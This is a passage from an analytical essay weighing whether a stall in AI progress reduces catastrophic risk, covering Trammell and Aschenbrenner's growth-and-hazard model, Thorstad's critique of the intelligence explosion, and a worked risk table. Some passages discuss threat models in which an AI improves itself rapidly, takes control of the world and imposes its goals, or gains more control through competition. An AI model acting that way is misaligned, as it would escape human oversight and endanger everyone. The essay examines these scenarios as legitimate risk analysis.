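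Concern about AI may also fade during a plateau. Public attention after GPT-4 reassured some of Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned participants, so a loss of attention should worry them. If nothing impressive appeared for ten years, safety researchers might lose their funding and legislators might turn to other things, leaving people less prepared at the end of the stall than at the start. This is a guess about politics, but it affects how much the step risk would fall, which is the most important factor in the calculation.

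### Can standing still be the dangerous choice?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue against stagnation in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They begin with a model in which the yearly hazard of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology and is never zero. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite amount, so the hazard must eventually fall toward zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. They argue that a return to the technology of 1924 would largely condemn humanity to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and that after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

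Nothing in this simple model guarantees that further progress would lower the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption in return for safety:

hazard = δ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety, and δ is a constant. The exponent α is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing in response. The exponent β is larger than α, so a society that spent all its gains from technology on safety would become safer. β is also above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns.

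As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. If the benefit of extra consumption diminishes quickly enough, the planner eventually spends so much on safety that the hazard, after first rising, falls toward zero and survival becomes possible. Pollution follows a similar pattern in countries that grow rich enough to clean up. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period.

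In their simulation, the risk of catastrophe today is about 0.1 percent a year. It rises for about another 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the same model, stagnation is safer than growth over the next 25 years, with a cumulative risk of 2.5 percent compared with 3.2 percent. A world that stagnated at today's hazard would take about 430 years to reach the 35 percent risk that the growing world faces in total. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued more generally that stagnation might be better if the hazard is low now and the peak ahead is very high. In the model, stagnation eventually leads to greater cumulative risk, which matters more to someone concerned about the next ten thousand years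 than to someone concerned about this century.

There are also more basic reasons not to apply the result to an AI plateau. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a world in which all technology stops. If only AI stops, people can go on improving vaccines, clean energy and methods of detecting new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their conclusion holds only for a balanced change in everything that affects the hazard. In one of their examples, speeding up one dangerous technology but not safety measures reduces the chance of survival to zero.

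AI risk may also be mostly step risk, which they treat separately. In that version the hazard grows with the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ. Covering a given stretch of progress at twice the speed takes half the time, so the risk from that stretch is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If ζ is higher, slower progress is safer, and if it is lower, faster progress is safer. (This leaves out changes in safety policy, which can favor speed.) But whenever ζ is above zero and the danger comes only from making progress, stopping completely is safest, because people never take the later steps.

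In a newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider both kinds of risk together and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes their explanation that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, and concludes that caution belongs in steering, "not in braking". But the 2024 version explicitly says that its argument doesn't count against regulating the use of risky technologies, and regulation is one of the main reasons the hazard falls in the model.

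The other weak point is the assumption of a sensible planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of growth. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that fear of conquest may lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Competition between AI companies could have the same effect. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that the philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model for tying risk to consumption when technology is the more likely source of the worst dangers. In the 2024 version, the hazard rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version withstands his criticism.

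Their model gives reason to doubt that a world without further progress is automatically safe, but much less reason to think that a stall in AI alone would be dangerous.

### Thorstad's case that slower growth means less risk

Thorstad has also made the most careful argument that doubts about AI progress should lower estimates of the danger. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he is skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that progress after that would be so fast or go so far. His view is therefore closer to expecting slower progress than to expecting a ceiling at today's level.

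Part of his case is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years for decades, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. Exponential growth can also be slower than it sounds. An intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubled every two years would take twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, the same increase takes less than 18 months.

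Thorstad then applies this to the best-known argument for existential risk, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a single AI improves so quickly that nobody can compete with it and then imposes its goals on everyone. Without the explosion, Thorstad says, anyone who still predicts an existential catastrophe must establish three more things. They must explain how an AI could take control of the world when its rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. They must show that a less powerful AI could destroy humanity at all, when even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of doing so. They must also explain why people should act now, when safety work on today's AI may be as irrelevant to later systems as work on past rule-based programs is to today's.

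If he is right about growth, slower progress both delays human-level AI and lowers the risk of catastrophe once it arrives, because that AI is less likely to leave everyone else behind. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute reasoned similarly, expecting smaller disasters to bring protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The premise has become harder to defend since 2024. AI does a growing share of AI research, and the time horizons that METR measures have been doubling faster than before. Both facts are compatible with rapid growth that later levels off, so they do not prove that an intelligence explosion is coming. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety within a short time. Such changes would weaken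 Thorstad's point about time to react, even if no AI ever became a thousand times more intelligent than people.

Each of Thorstad's three points also has a limit. Several competing AIs might keep one another in check, but competition could also push their owners to give them more control than the owners would like. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports the view that existing AI is unlikely to cause extinction, but not that it is unlikely to kill a great many people. Thorstad is right that some safety work done now will be wasted, but laws, inspection bodies and international agreements take years to set up and may still be useful if the technology changes.

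### How much comfort a stall forecast justifies

A forecaster can combine these possibilities by giving each kind of future its own probability and risk. Suppose someone thinks a stall is 90 percent likely, and that the step risk is 10 percent today but would be 5 percent after a 30-year pause. They also think that AI at about today's level carries a yearly hazard of 0.03 percent, which ends once people have made the crossing safely. For a catastrophe caused by AI within a century, they get:

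| Future | Probability | Risk in that future | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| A 30-year pause, then superhuman AI | 60% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| A permanent ceiling | 30% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.4% |

The forecaster in the table would cut their estimate roughly in half if they were 90 percent sure of a stall. The LEAP experts' medians imply a larger reduction, from 10 percent if progress to 2030 is rapid to 2 percent if it is slow, but not to zero. To get below 1 percent, the forecaster would have to be almost certain that the ceiling is permanent and also put the yearly hazard from AI at that ceiling below 0.01 percent.

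Dismissing AI risk is easier to defend if "catastrophe" means only human extinction. Someone who is convinced that AI will never become much more capable than it is today, and who thinks that misuse of such AI could kill millions but not everyone, can coherently call the existential risk from AI negligible. They can't use the same reasoning to dismiss disasters short of extinction.

A forecast of a plateau mainly changes which problems are urgent. If superhuman AI is at least thirty years away, governments have more time to write rules for it, and researchers can work on basic questions instead of quick fixes for the next model. Protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories from people who misuse existing AI would still be urgent, because that AI would remain in use throughout the plateau.
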